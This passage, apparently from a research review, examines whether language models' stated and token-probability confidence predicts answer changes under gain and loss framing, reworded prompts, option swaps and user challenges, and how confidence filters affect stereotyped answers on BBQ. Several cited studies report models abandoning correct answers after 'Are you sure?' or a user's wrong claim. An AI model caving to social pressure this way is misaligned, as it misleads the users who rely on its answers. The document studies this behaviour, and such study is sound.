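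An item-level test on this benchmark would also be hard to interpret because "uncertain" is both a recommendation and an expression of low confidence. A change from "uncertain" to "no" is therefore partly a change in confidence.

### Why repeated answers agree

To compare framing with ordinary random variation, the benchmark's developers rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and ran each prompt three times on three models. Two runs of the same wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a gain-framed run and a loss-framed run disagreed 34.3% of the time. The 7.1% figure implies that at least 89% of the prompts produced the same recommendation in all three runs.

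Repeated runs agree because they all use the same frame. Suppose a model answers "uncertain" 98% of the time and "no" 2% of the time under the gain wording, and the reverse under the loss wording. Two runs with the same wording disagree about 4% of the time (2 × 0.98 × 0.02), but a gain run and a loss run disagree about 96% of the time.

The developers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. This makes repeated runs more alike, but more random sampling doesn't always expose the problem. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used a temperature of 1 and still got unanimous answers that depended on the frame. They gave six chat models four problems in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares were at risk. The safe option kept a third for certain, and the risky option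 kept either everything or nothing.

GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in all 120 runs with the gain wording but in only 38% of runs with the loss wording, a gap of 62 percentage points. Across models, the gap ranged from 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 points for Llama 4 Maverick. Chandramouli and Gernand didn't record confidence, but agreement across repeated samples is a confidence signal. GPT-4.1's answers agreed perfectly under the gain wording, yet most of them changed under the loss wording.

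They also cite a study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the frame affected choices like these in ordinary conversational models but not in models that reason before answering. This result may not hold for advice. GPT-5, a reasoning model, changed a third of its recommendations in FrameBench-HPS, where often no calculation could settle the answer.

### Stating both probabilities

A simple remedy is to replace either wording with a sentence that gives both the 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome and the 40% chance that it will not. In the test with conversational prompts, this cut the share of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%. Telling the models to work out both probabilities themselves and disregard the wording cut the share only to 22.8%. The average difference in stated confidence fell from 0.48 points to 0.15 with the first remedy and to 0.40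 with the second.

The first remedy works largely because it turns the gain and loss versions into the same sentence. The remaining 6.7% is close to the disagreement between repeated runs. The result shows that software can remove this kind of framing before the text reaches the model, but not that the models have become less sensitive to framing. The standard sentence also has its own frame, because it always mentions the positive outcome first, and this could still make a model consistently too cautious or too optimistic.

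The remedy would be harder to apply to real messages than to the benchmark, where the developers already knew which phrase contained the probability. A user may mention a failure rate, a survival rate or no number at all.

Giving a model more information about the options narrows the framing gap less reliably. Chandramouli and Gernand let the models choose up to four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. With two cards, every model's gap was smaller than with none. With four, GPT-4.1's gap fell to 4 points, but GPT-4o-mini's was 66, slightly more than its original 60. Most cards also gave reasons to avoid the risky option, so they could have narrowed the gap by making the safe option more attractive under the loss wording, without making the models less sensitive to framing.

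### The same choice with different confidence

As the two-option model predicts, a frame can move a language model's probabilities without changing its choice. Imperatrice and colleagues tested this by giving Jev a classic choice between a certain and a risky outcome, and an edited version of that choice. They ran each version 250 times for each combination of frame and option order. The confidence ranges in the table cover both option orders.

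| Problem | Frame | Chose the certain option | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | Gain | 500 of 500 | about 90% |
| Classic | Loss | 485 of 500 | 16–25% |
| Edited | Gain | 500 of 500 | 32–43% |
| Edited | Loss | 500 of 500 | 57–60% |

In the original human study, the share choosing the certain option fell from 72% to 22%. By that standard Jev barely responded to the frame, but its confidence fell from 90% to 16–25%. With two options, those confidences correspond to probabilities of 95% and 58–63%, so the loss frame lowered the log-odds of Jev's answer by about 2.5. A shift that large would have reversed any choice with a starting probability below about 92%, so Jev's answer survived only because it started at 95%.

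In the edited problem, the loss frame made Jev more confident in the certain option. A fixed correction for loss wording would therefore have made the results worse on one of the two problems. Two problems are too few to show how often the effect would reverse across a wider range, and repeating each prompt 250 times only measures how much Jev varies on that prompt.

The few changes in Jev's answers came with low confidence. All 15 risky choices were made under the loss frame of the classic problem, where average confidence was at most 25%. But confidence was about 90% under the gain frame, so someone who saw only that version would have had no reason to expect a close decision under the other wording.

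The shift also affects software that acts on confidence, even though Jev recommends the same option throughout. With a 50% confidence threshold, software would accept Jev's answer to the classic problem under the gain frame but send it to a person to decide under the loss frame. For the edited problem, it would do the opposite.

Mentioning money already spent on a project had a similar effect. Jev rejected further investment in all 2,000 responses, but the mention raised the probability it assigned to investing from at most 1% to between 6% and 9%.

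High confidence in one version of a problem is also weak evidence about whether Jev will get another version right. Jev was always wrong on the edited conjunction problem described earlier, with a confidence of about 95%. It was right in all 500 responses on the classic version, but the probabilities it returned correspond to a confidence of only 87% in one order and 73% in the other.

Besides the edited problem, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 others testing the same rule, that two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. Jev broke the rule in 54% of 15,000 responses. It was always right on eleven problems and always wrong on nine. On two others, reversing the options moved its accuracy from 0% to 100%. The researchers report no confidence values for these problems, so it is unclear whether Jev was less confident on those where the order of the options mattered.

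### Requests to reconsider

In a conversation, the frame can also be social. A user who writes "please think again carefully" adds no facts about the problem but may imply that the answer was wrong.

Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tried this on three models from 2024. On 187 questions about cause and effect, the request made GPT-4o change 17% of its answers, GPT-4 Turbo 61% and Mistral Large 2 87%. Only about 1% of answers differed between independent runs of the same questions, so random variation explains very little of these changes. When the researchers added that they always ask for a double-check, the rates fell to 4%, 50% and 71%. Asking for a confidence score beforehand lowered them further.

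Stated confidence predicted these changes poorly. On 250 logic problems, GPT-4 Turbo gave every answer a confidence of 100, then changed 88% of its answers when asked to think again. On the questions about cause and effect, all three models were modestly more likely to keep answers they had given a confidence of at least 95. The published rates imply AUROCs of about 0.64 for GPT-4o, 0.55 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.58 for Mistral Large 2.

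Token-probability confidence did better. Answers with a higher probability were consistently more likely to survive, though Pawitan and Holmes note that the models still easily changed answers with a probability of around 0.9. The median probability was above 0.995 in three of the four combinations of model and task that they examined, so an answer at 0.9 was usually among the model's less certain ones. A much higher threshold might still have picked out many of the answers that changed, as with the answers Qwen3-8B chose from a list.

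More recent models can also abandon many correct answers. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) present the Certainty Robustness Benchmark, a set of 200 maths and reasoning questions. After the model answers, the user replies either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was correct.

| Model | Correct at first | Abandoned after "Are you sure?" | Abandoned after "You are wrong!" |
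|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its correct answers after a mild question but fewer than a quarter after a flat contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse. An estimate of stability under one challenge can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model and questions. There was no control in which the user simply repeated the question, so some of these answers might have changed without any challenge.

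In a separate conversation, Saadat and Nemzer asked for a confidence score from 1 to 100. They added the score when the answer was right, subtracted it when the answer was wrong, and averaged the results. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0, which they interpret as good calibration. But a model with its accuracy would also get 69.0 by answering "100" every time, because the measure rewards both accuracy and well-placed confidence. Answering "100" every time would have given GPT-5.2 a score of 33.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 31.0. They actually scored 42.7 and 39.4, so both were less confident on average when they were wrong.

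The two models whose confidence was shown to separate right answers from wrong ones also abandoned more correct answers than the other models did. Saadat and Nemzer don't report whether the abandoned answers had lower confidence than the ones the models kept.

### Claims about the answer

Users who object to an answer often suggest another one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the objection and the suggestion separately. The small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, about 119 of them correctly. Asking again made it lose only 5 correct answers. Saying "I think that's wrong" made it lose 71 and fix 12 wrong ones. Stating a wrong answer without any criticism made it lose 77 correct answers, and stating the right answer made it fix 57 wrong ones. An objection alone made the model change many of its answers, while a suggested answer also determined what it changed them to.

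When the user objected and suggested a wrong answer, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average probability of the words in its answer rose slightly. But stated confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user just asked again and almost no answers changed, so a drop in stated confidence was a poor sign that the model had given in.

A third signal, the model's own judgment of whether its current answer was true, was more informative. Tran asked the model for this judgment and read the probability of "true" from its output. The probability hardly changed after a simple repeat of the question, but when the model abandoned a correct answer for the user's wrong one, it fell by 0.85, leaving a low probability for the answer the model had just adopted. A check like this could catch such changes after they happen, but it doesn't predict them from the first answer.

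The wording of the claim also matters. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 open models about 42,000 factual questions, both alone and with a right or wrong claim from the user. The claims came in 21 wordings, which varied features such as the user's certainty, expertise and source. On average across models and topics, a wrong claim made the models abandon about 20% of their correct answers, and a right claim made them abandon about 5%. The 5% is a rough estimate of how many answers change just because the prompt contains extra text.

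The most effective wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, this wording lowered average accuracy by 29 percentage points. The next most effective, which attributed a claim to an expert, lowered it by 16 points. It made little difference whether the user claimed to be an expert or whether the user would be evaluating the response.

Seo and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the response. On the hardest questions, confidence rose after the user made a claim, whether the claim was right or wrong. On the easiest questions, it barely changed. Wrong claims also changed more correct answers on the hardest questions than on easier ones. Confidence measured after a user makes a claim may therefore already have been raised by that claim, mostly on the hardest questions. Seo and colleagues didn't test whether confidence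 before the claim predicted which answers would change.

### When a changed answer is reasonable

A user's claim can be evidence, so a model that never changes its answer would be ignoring useful information. For a question with two options, Bayes' rule gives a standard for how much an opposing opinion should count:

new log-odds = log-odds of the initial confidence − log-odds of the adviser's accuracy

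If a model is 80% confident and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63% (in log-odds, 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54), so it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. An adviser who is right 50% of the time provides no information and should have no effect.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city and measured its confidence from calibrated token probabilities. They then gave it the answer and accuracy of a fictional second language model. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, it switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above a threshold.

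| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence below which switching is justified | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | never justified | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In this experiment, Gemma's confidence in each answer predicted well whether the answer would change. The switching rate dropped steeply as confidence rose past a threshold, but the threshold depended on the adviser. An answer with 85% confidence would usually survive disagreement from the least accurate adviser but change after disagreement from either of the two more accurate ones. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule.

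Showing Gemma its first answer reduced how often it switched after opposing advice, from 85% to 39%. It also made Gemma more confident when it received no advice, so some of this stability came from sticking to its earlier answer rather than using the evidence better.

Even "Are you sure?" could be weak evidence, since people may ask it more often when an answer looks wrong. A model that used this hint well would mostly change its wrong answers. When asked this, GPT-5.2 instead abandoned 72 of its 133 correct answers and corrected only 6 of its 67 wrong ones. By contrast, the models that Seo and colleagues tested corrected about 53% of their wrong answers when the user's claim was right, and gave up 20% of their correct answers when the user's claim was wrong.

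A model that resists false claims may also ignore true ones. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions about images. Unsupported claims by the user made the models abandon between 6% and 73% of their correct answers, after the changes in a control with no claim were subtracted. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate but also corrected the fewest of its own mistakes, so a low rate alone doesn't show that a model weighs claims sensibly. Grok 4.6 resisted almost as well and corrected many more.

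Some wordings also change the question. If a user writes that "we" believe something and asks what "we" believe, repeating the claim is arguably correct even when it is false. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of their largest effect.

Changes between gain and loss frames are harder to justify, because both frames give the same odds. But a person who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried about losing money than one who mentions the 60% chance of success. Most FrameBench-HPS scenarios don't say how much the person would mind a bad outcome, so a model could reasonably treat the wording as a hint and give more cautious advice. Stating both probabilities would remove that hint along with the bias. When software fills in a prompt from a database, however, the wording doesn't reflect anyone's worries, so there is no reason for the advice to depend on it.

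## Whether the confidence report itself is stable

Most of the experiments described so far asked for confidence in only one way. But a request for confidence is also a prompt, so rewording it can change the score, just as rewording a question can change the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence reports, for instance, varied more in an experiment that asked for probabilities than in one that offered a choice of three words.

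Suppose software keeps answers with a stated confidence of at least 80, and the same answer gets 85 under one wording of the request and 75 under another. If the second wording lowers every score by ten points, lowering the threshold to 70 keeps exactly the same answers, and the AUROC doesn't change. If the second wording changes which answers get the highest scores, no threshold can fix it. Any finding about which answers flip would then hold only for the wording the researchers used.

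Rewording the question and rewording the confidence request test different things. A reworded question can lead to a different answer, and the two confidence scores should then differ if one answer is more likely to be right. If the experimenter keeps the question and answer fixed and rewords only the request, any change in the score must come from the new wording or from random variation between runs.

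### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, varied both prompts. They compared ten ways of estimating confidence on four sets of short factual questions, using 11 models, including GPT-4o. They define three properties of a confidence score:

- *Robustness* means that confidence stays the same when the question's wording changes but the answer doesn't. They asked each question in ten ways, kept the wordings that led to the same answer as the first, and took the standard deviation of the scores. Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation.
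- *Stability* uses the same formula, but for equivalent answers sampled repeatedly from one prompt. It describes the confidence score, not the answer.
- *Sensitivity* is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

For example, suppose a model gives two equivalent answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, and a different answer with confidence 0.4. The first two scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, so stability is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. They differ from the third score by 0.45 on average and from each other by 0.05 (counting each score's comparison with itself), so sensitivity is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

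The table shows the range of average results across the four question sets for six of the ten methods. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, not how well it predicts flips.

| Method | Robustness | Sensitivity | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.98–0.99 | 0.03–0.08 | 0.60–0.66 |
| Likelihood of the answer's tokens | 0.94–0.95 | 0.16–0.20 | 0.68–0.84 |
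| The same likelihood, rescaled | 0.99 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.68–0.84 |
| Probability of "true" when the model checks its answer | 0.93–0.95 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Probe that reads activations after the answer | 0.86–0.92 | 0.10–0.23 | 0.67–0.88 |
| Probe that reads activations after the question | 0.96–0.98 | 0.00 | 0.64–0.82 |

The high robustness of stated confidence may mean little, because a score can look robust simply by hardly varying. The second and third rows show that rescaling the likelihood into a narrower range, without changing the order of the scores, leaves the AUROC the same but raises robustness to 0.99 and cuts sensitivity by about three quarters. Stated confidence also has low sensitivity, which suggests that it looks robust partly because it hardly varies.

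A confidence score with low sensitivity could still predict flips. The last probe doesn't take the answer as input, but some questions are more likely than others to produce flips, and a score based on the question alone could identify them. It couldn't help choose between the two answers after a flip, because both would get the same score.

Robustness also excludes any wording that changed the answer, and those cases matter most here. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, only 64% of the prompts produced the same answer as the first prompt, compared with 88% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Xia and colleagues don't report whether confidence was lower on the questions where the answer changed.

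The study also held the answer fixed and varied the request for the model's stated confidence. Three versions used different number scales, two replaced "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty", and two offered a list of phrases from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Robustness was 0.913, compared with 0.986 when the question prompt varied. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of 8.7 and 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. The 1.4-point figure is small partly because the model usually saw nearly the same question, answer and request each time.

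Averages can hide large changes. In one example, a Mistral model named the same chemical element under all ten wordings of a question, but stated 100% confidence for five of them and 0% for the other five. Its robustness on that question was 0.5, the lowest possible value when confidence is scored from 0 to 1.

### Similar scores in a different order

An October 2026 study by Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, seems to contradict these high robustness scores. They asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They decided before the experiment that the formats would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 to count as measures of the same thing.

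| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

In the third format, a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned zero. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so a model should answer whenever p is above two thirds. The models gave 13,121 of their 15,000 answers a confidence score of 90 or more, yet they passed on 26.8% of those questions.

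The two studies can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose a model gives four answers confidences of 90, 92, 95 and 98 under one request, and 98, 95, 92 and 90 under another. The average standard deviation per answer is 2.75 points, so robustness is 0.97, but the order is reversed, so the rank correlation is −1. When nearly all scores are above 90, small changes in the scores can greatly change the ranking.

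The studies also varied the request in different ways. Most of the requests Xia and colleagues compared still asked for a number, and those scores agreed better with one another than with the phrases. Passing isn't purely a confidence report, because a model may pass when it is being cautious. Model size probably matters too. Xia and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across requests, and the largest model Ghosh and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, compared with 123 billion for the largest Mistral model. Ghosh and colleagues also don't specify whether models rated the same written answer in all three formats.

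More capable models did better in a September 2026 experiment that kept the answer fixed. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) showed DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 their own answers to 99 trivia questions and asked how likely each was to be correct. They then paraphrased the request, or asked for the probability that the answer was wrong and subtracted it from one.

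Scores moved by 4 to 8 points on average. The new wording would have moved between 4 and 9 of the 99 answers across an 80% threshold. Recent chat models changed their verdicts at a similar rate in the swap tests (1 to 6 per 100), although the tasks were very different. So the decision to keep an answer can be about as unstable as the answer itself.

The ranking held up better, with an AUROC for correctness above 0.9 in every version that Meyer and colleagues report. It fell from 0.959 to 0.927 and 0.909 for Sonnet, and with the paraphrase it rose from 0.920 to 0.944 for DeepSeek. With only eight or nine wrong answers per model, these differences may be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues also report no repeats of the identical request, so some of the movement could be random, especially for Sonnet, whose temperature they couldn't set.

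### Overconfident and missing reports

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, reworded the question in five ways and used the same confidence request after each version. On MMLU-Pro, where their five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. On four easier benchmarks, stated confidence was often about as well calibrated as the token probabilities, or better.

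Overconfident scores can still predict flips, but a threshold set for one way of asking for confidence may not suit another. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, the gap for Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60 points to 32, although the second figure comes from a single wording of the question because the others produced too few readable scores. The gap changed by less than 10 points for the other four models.

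Some replies contained no readable score at all. The table shows how often software could extract one from the replies of Mistral-7B.

| Benchmark | Standard question, decimal | Standard question, percentage | Question without an instruction, decimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 0.2% | 32.4% | 98.8% |
| Logical inference (MNLI) | 4.6% | 13.4% | 100% |
| News topics (AG News) | 0.6% | 10.0% | 99.4% |
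| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 20.6% | 77.6% | 100% |
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.4% | 64.2% | 95.2% |

The first and third columns use the same confidence request, so the wording of the question alone determined whether most of the scores were usable. On the film reviews, one wording produced only one readable score in 500 replies. Averaging over all the wordings would show a moderate failure rate and could hide the fact that nearly all the failures came from one or two wordings. Dropping the unreadable replies would then mean that the flip analysis covered different questions under different wordings.

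Confidence taken from token probabilities avoids unreadable replies, but it also depends on how researchers calculate it. Rescaling the option letters' probabilities to sum to one changed the calibration error by an average of 15 percentage points across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and wording.

The rule for extracting answers from replies can create false flips. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for step-by-step reasoning on the science questions but scored only the first character of the reply, average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 76%, and having the model add a final letter raised it to 81%. A rewording study that scored only the first character would have counted most of these questions as flips.

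### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Text that has nothing to do with the question can also change the confidence report. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put short remarks before the questions in eight classification tasks. Some praised the model's last answer, some criticised it, and others were irrelevant, such as a comment about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table gives averages over three small models.

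| Remark | Stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. Criticism raised confidence no more than irrelevant remarks did, so its effect may come from the extra text rather than the tone. Praise added only another 0.16 points. Unlike the gain and loss frames, which moved recommendations and confidence together, these remarks did not redescribe the problem.

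The weaker correlations are more worrying than the higher averages, because they mean the order of the scores probably changed too. Telling the models to base their confidence on their own output probabilities made no significant difference. Even without any remarks, stated confidence correlated only weakly with token-probability confidence on individual questions, with an average correlation of 0.135 in a larger comparison of 30 models.

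Some prompts also included two solved questions with confidence scores to show the model the format, and these example scores affected the model's own. The model's scores varied less when both examples had the same score, and a very high example score pushed them towards 8 to 10.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Wording strongly affects stated confidence. Agreement across repeated samples is an alternative measure that doesn't require asking the model for its confidence, but the evidence on how well it works is mixed.

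Meyer and colleagues sampled three more answers to each trivia question and counted how many matched the original. This count separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet. The confidence each model stated with its answer did better, at 0.96 and 0.94. All three extra samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers and two of Sonnet's eight.

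Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite with ten samples per question. They compared signals using the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and the score splits into three parts:

Brier score ≈ calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is high when answers at some confidence levels are much more accurate than answers at others. The uncertainty term depends only on the model's overall accuracy, so it is the same for every signal. On 842 questions, agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), even though its calibration error was larger. Stated confidence seemed well calibrated mainly because, after adjustment, its values stayed close to the overall accuracy of 28%.

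The number of samples may explain some of the disagreement, since three extra answers allow only four possible scores, but the choice of models probably matters more. The small Qwen models' stated confidence contained little information, so agreement easily beat it. DeepSeek and Sonnet already stated their confidence well. Agreement is therefore a better substitute for a poor confidence report than for a good one. It also requires several times as many calls.

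Both experiments tested whether answers were correct, not whether they flipped. Samples from a single presentation of a question can also agree on an answer that changes when the question is presented differently, as GPT-4.1's did in the framing experiments.

### Evidence that confidence guides behaviour

A model whose confidence reports are unstable may still have an underlying confidence signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether models use confidence to decide whether to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The researchers then gave it the same questions with a fifth option, not answering, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

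GPT-4o declined to answer 56.6% of the questions. Its calibrated token-probability confidence from the first round was a much better predictor of when it would decline than the question's difficulty or topic. It declined about half the time when its confidence had been 77%, and each 10-point drop in confidence made declining about 12 points more likely. The first round didn't include declining as a fifth option, so the choice to decline couldn't have influenced these confidence values.

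In all four models that the researchers analysed, stated confidence also helped predict passing even after they accounted for token-probability confidence, although it was worse than token-probability confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4. In the small Qwen models, the stated numbers had a near-zero link to passing. The results may differ because the four models were larger and chose from ten ordered phrases instead of writing a number.

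In the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the average difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma declined to answer 66.5% of them when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

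This shows that something in the activations controls passing, but it may not be a general sense of confidence. The researchers defined high confidence by how far the best answer's probability exceeded the probability of passing, so their intervention may have directly changed Gemma's tendency to pass. The evidence from GPT-4o's first round doesn't have this problem, but it is correlational.

The second round also hints at a link between confidence and stable answers, because it presented the questions to GPT-4o differently. GPT-4o's original choice remained the most probable of the four real answers on 82% of the questions, and its probabilities for those four answers shifted less on the questions it answered than on those it passed. Since it mostly passed when its confidence was low, low confidence and unstable probabilities seem to go together. However, the warning was more than a neutral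 change of presentation.

Even the models' behaviour depended on the prompt's wording. In another test, the researchers told the models to pass on a question whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. With the prompt used for GPT-4o, Gemma passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma pass every time at a threshold of 100%. So a model can have an internal signal that affects its behaviour under some prompts but not others.

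### What an experimenter must hold fixed

To test whether confidence predicts flips, the experimenter should first record the model's answer to the original question. The experimenter should then quote that question and answer in a separate request for a confidence score, before giving the model the reordered or reworded version. Asking for the answer and the score together can affect other confidence signals. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered the average token-probability confidence of models without instruction tuning from 62% to between 57% and 60%.

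The request for confidence should have the same wording, scale and example scores for every question, as should any text before it. The rules for reading answers and scores also need to stay the same and work for every format in the experiment. Answers with unreadable scores should count as discarded by the filter, so that they stay in the results. For token probabilities, the experimenter must use one formula throughout.

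Both prompts also need to be repeated unchanged as a control. The experimenter can then reword the confidence request while keeping the answers and the list of flips fixed. If the AUROC for flips is 0.85 with one request and 0.60 with another, the 0.85 reflects the wording of the first request more than the model. If the AUROC stays near 0.85 but many scores cross the threshold, the ranking is reliable, but each request needs its own threshold. None of the six studies reports this test for flips.

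## What filtering on confidence removes and what it leaves

A *confidence filter* keeps answers above a confidence threshold and discards the rest or sends them elsewhere. For example, when Jev compared pairs of answers, it passed the verdicts it was unsure of to GPT-6 Astra. Answers that flip tend to have lower confidence, so a filter should remove many of them. Systematic bias is harder to remove this way, because a model can be confidently and consistently wrong, as Jev was on the edited conjunction problem.

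### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model answers questions about two people, one of whom fits a stereotype, and the text doesn't establish which of them is the right answer. The content margin (d in the two-option model) is the log-odds of the stereotyped answer before any effect of option order. Across many questions, it is normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Option order then shifts the log-odds by 0.5 in either direction.

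An answer flips if its content margin is between −0.5 and 0.5, as it is for 34% of questions. On content alone, the model favours the stereotyped answer 69% of the time. The table shows the effect of a filter that requires a wider margin in either direction. *Coverage* is the share of answers the filter keeps.

| Smallest margin kept | Order-free confidence | Coverage | Flip rate | Stereotyped share |
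|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 50% | 100% | 34% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 66% | 0% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 73% | 38% | 0% | 82% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 18% | 0% | 87% |

The mildest filter already removes every flip. Stricter filters only raise the share of stereotyped answers among those that remain. Out of 1,000 questions, the strictest filter cuts the stereotyped answers from 691 to 159 and the other answers from 309 to 23, so the stereotyped share rises from 69% to 87%.

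For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the ratio of stereotyped to other answers at a margin of m is e^(2μm/σ²). Here the ratio is e^m, which is 1.6 at a margin of 0.5 and 4.5 at 1.5. If the model had no lean (μ = 0), the ratio would be 1 at every margin. The filter therefore selects the answers where the lean is strongest, but it doesn't create the lean.

A filter can affect a bias in three ways. It *reduces* the bias if fewer biased answers get through and their share of the remaining answers doesn't grow. It *concentrates* the bias if that share grows, even if the number of biased answers falls. It *hides* the bias if the model still leans one way but the answers that get through no longer show it.

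### How BBQ measures stereotyped answers

Most of the relevant evidence comes from *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of 58,492 multiple-choice questions, generated from templates, about age, gender, race, religion and other characteristics. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The question is either who is bad at maths or who is good at it, and the options are the girl, the boy and some version of "unknown".

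The ambiguous version gives no other information, so "unknown" is correct. The disambiguated version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, which settles the answer. An answer counts as stereotyped if it names the girl as bad at maths or the boy as good at it. Asking both who is bad at maths and who is good at it separates the stereotype from a general preference for saying "the girl", which would give one stereotyped answer and one that goes against the stereotype.

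The bias score has two parts:

s_DIS = 2 × (stereotyped answers / answers that name a person) − 1

s_AMB = (1 − accuracy) × s_DIS

The first formula measures the direction of the answers that name someone. Parrish and colleagues use it alone for disambiguated questions, but for ambiguous questions they multiply it by the error rate, because biased answers do more harm when the model gives them more often. Accuracy on ambiguous questions is the share of "unknown" answers.

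If a model names a person in 40% of ambiguous questions and follows the stereotype in 75% of those, its score is 0.4 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.2, or 20 out of 100. If it names a person in only 1% of them but follows the stereotype every time, its score is 1 out of 100. A model can therefore have a low score even when the few answers that name a person are strongly biased. Parrish and colleagues also warn that a score near zero doesn't prove a model is unbiased, because the score reflects only 25 templates in each category.

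### Confidence and flips in the Málaga audit

In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) used BBQ and two other bias tests to audit typed decision models and the language models behind some of them. They collected 1.64 million decisions from twelve models, one of which they ran both with and without written reasoning. They asked every BBQ question twice, the second time with the first two options swapped and the third left in place.

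The swap never changed an answer from Von, a typed model whose design ignores option order, and it changed at most 2.1% of Jev's answers in any category. It changed 22% to 33% of Laya's answers, depending on the category, and up to 72.6% of answers from the small chat model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Repeating the audit on ten of the thirteen setups with the questions in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of decisions, so random variation explains very little of the effect of the swap.

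Eight of the models output a confidence value. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compared flipped and stable items for each combination of model and dataset that had at least one flip. Mean confidence was lower on the flipped items in 79 of 82 comparisons, and the median gap was 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one item, Jev's answer switched between "can't be determined" and "the physician", with confidence values of 0.43 and 0.34. On another, its answer was the physician in both orders, with values of 0.94 and 0.92.

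This is broad evidence that confidence and stability go together, but it consists of averages. The audit gives no AUROC and doesn't report how many flips had high confidence, so we can't tell from it what share of flips a given confidence threshold would filter out.

### Bias scores among confident answers

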